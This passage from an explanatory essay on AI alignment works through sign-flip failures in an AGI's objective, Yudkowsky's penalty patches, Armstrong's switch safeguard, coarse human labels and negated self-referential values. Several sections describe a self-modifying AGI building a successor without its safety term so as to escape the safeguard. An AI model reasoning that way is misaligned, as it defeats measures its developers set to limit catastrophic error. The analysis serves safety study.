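Here W gives an enormous penalty to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with one particular meaningless number on it. A system that maximizes −U would then fill the universe with such papers. Everyone would die, but the outcome would be no worse than a universe filled with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make the papers rather than to hurt people.

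The table assigns invented scores to four outcomes, and the last four columns give each outcome's score for a system with different signs:

| Outcome | V | W | V + W | −V − W | −V + W | V − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Everyone dies, universe of paperclips | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| People live on in torment | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
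| Everyone dies, universe of papers | −100 | −10,000 | −10,100 | 10,100 | −9,900 | 9,900 |

The system chooses flourishing if both signs are correct and papers if both are reversed. But if only V flips, it chooses torment, so the patch gives no protection. This was the main objection in the forum debate, and the error is realistic. If V comes from a reward model and programmers add W separately, a bug in the reward model's output would affect V alone. In the GPT-2 run, too, the score was reversed while the KL penalty kept its correct sign.

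The last column shows that the patch, by introducing W, also creates a new risk. If only W flips, a system with the correct V still kills everyone to make papers.

Yudkowsky rejects the patch for another reason. An AGI that can design its own successor would have an incentive to delete W. Nobody would bother to make the papers if U didn't rank them as the worst possible outcome, so the AGI can make them less likely by building a successor without W.

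Suppose the successor's objective has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. If the successor keeps W, a flip leads to papers, which the present system scores at −10,100, for an expected loss of 0.0101. If the successor lacks W, a flip leads to torment, which it scores at −1,000, for an expected loss of 0.001. The present system chooses a successor without W, because W makes it score papers about ten times worse than torment.

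His amended patch uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen anyway at least once in the history of the universe, such as three red pebbles coming to rest in a row on a beach. Deleting W no longer prevents the event, so the system has a reason to leave a successor that guards against it. The penalty must also be small enough that the system spends only a little effort on pebbles and the rest on V.

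The numbers show why this can work. Let p be the chance of a flip and M the penalty for a universe full of pebble rows, in which everyone is again dead. Let c be the penalty for the rows that would form naturally if nobody prevented them. If the system keeps W, its expected loss from a flip is p(100 + M). If it deletes W, it loses c from the natural rows and 1,000p from a flip. Ignoring the small cost of guarding against pebbles, it keeps W when

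p(M − 900) < c

A flipped system prefers pebbles to torment only if M exceeds 900. In the original patch c is zero, so the present system would delete any W large enough to divert a flipped system. With c = 1 and p at one in a million, both conditions hold for any M between 900 and about a million. But the amended patch still fails if V flips alone.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a different safeguard. Let G score the state of the world from 0 to 1, and let X be a trivial feature that the system can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The system maximizes X·G, so it normally sets X to 1 and makes G as high as possible. If the sign is flipped by accident, the system maximizes −X·G instead, so it sets X to −1 and still makes G as high as possible.

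This protects against any number of stray minus signs, whether they affect G alone or the whole product. It fails if the system learned its score from swapped labels and ended up with 1 − G, because it would then seek the worst world with X at 1. The device also gives a self-modifying system the same reason to remove it. Under the original objective, an excellent world with X at −1 scores −1, the lowest possible value, while a ruined world scores 0. The system would therefore prefer a successor that ignores the switch and ruins the world if the sign flips.

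### A system that never represents the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky prefers to build an early AGI without a description of the worst outcomes. It would be a Task AGI, which carries out limited jobs for its operators and doesn't try to achieve everything people value. It would avoid changing the world in ways the operators had not approved, so it could avoid terrible outcomes without having them described. Reversing the sign of its objective might still kill everyone, but the objective would not specify anything worse.

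Developers should therefore not give an early AGI the goal of learning all human values. One flipped sign would make a system designed to find out what people want and provide it use that knowledge to deny it instead. The system could do this even if no programmer had ever written V down.

Learning from human labels might still be safe if the labels are coarse. Arbital suggests that labelers give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. A reversed system would then seek bad outcomes but have no reason to prefer torment to a quick death. OpenAI's instructions to its labelers did the opposite on a small scale by singling out explicit text as especially bad.

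One reader of the Arbital article objected that learning what people value necessarily reveals what they disvalue. To learn whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, a system has to compare eating it with not eating it, and to learn that she values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. The objection applies most strongly to reward models, which learn from such comparisons and so rank bad outcomes as well as good ones.

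Using coarse labels partly addresses this objection. If labelers never compare one terrible outcome with another, their labels can't rank the two. But a capable system may learn what people fear most from other sources, such as books. Yudkowsky's design therefore depends on the objective not using that knowledge. He acknowledges that a simple error might still lead the system to the true V.

A second reader pointed out that a system which treats all terrible outcomes alike cannot choose the lesser evil. If extinction and endless torment were the only options, it would be indifferent between them. The same problem could arise with a single patient, if the system refused to help someone who was severely ill and begging to die.

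The harm done by coarse labels depends on how often a correctly signed system must choose between extinction and torment. In the table, torment is 900 points worse than extinction. Suppose a reversed system would cause extinction with coarse labels and torment with detailed ones. Coarse labels would then improve the outcome by 900 points whenever the sign flips, but worsen it by 450 points on average whenever a correctly signed system faces that choice and picks at random. They are worth having if a flip is more than half as likely as such a choice. A Task AGI that asks its operators before acting would make fewer of these choices alone, though it might not have time to ask in an emergency.

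### Negating an agent that refers to itself

The arguments about V and −V assume that negating an agent's values has one clear meaning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that it may not, if the values refer to the agent who holds them. Suppose a woman wants people who share her values to thrive and people who don't to suffer. If somebody negates her values, she wants people who share them to suffer and the others to thrive. But "her values" could now mean the ones she had before or the ones she has afterwards:

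| | People with her original values | People with the negated values |
|---|---|---|
| What she wanted originally | Thrive | Suffer |
| Negated, "her values" means the original ones | Suffer | Thrive |
| Negated, "her values" means the new ones | Thrive | Suffer |

On the second reading, she wants the same thing for each group as she did at the start, because the negation changes both her wishes and the group she means, and the two changes cancel out.

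A programmer can remove the ambiguity by replacing "people like me" with a fixed list of names or a stored description of the original values. A sign flip would then always turn the system against the same people. If the software instead looks up the system's current values each time, the effect of a flip depends on whether the lookup returns the old values or the new ones.

Ngo also noted that some behaviour that looks like a value may be a strategy. People may take revenge because a reputation for it deters attackers. An agent with negated values could have the same reason to build that reputation, so flipping the sign of its objective would not necessarily make it forgiving.
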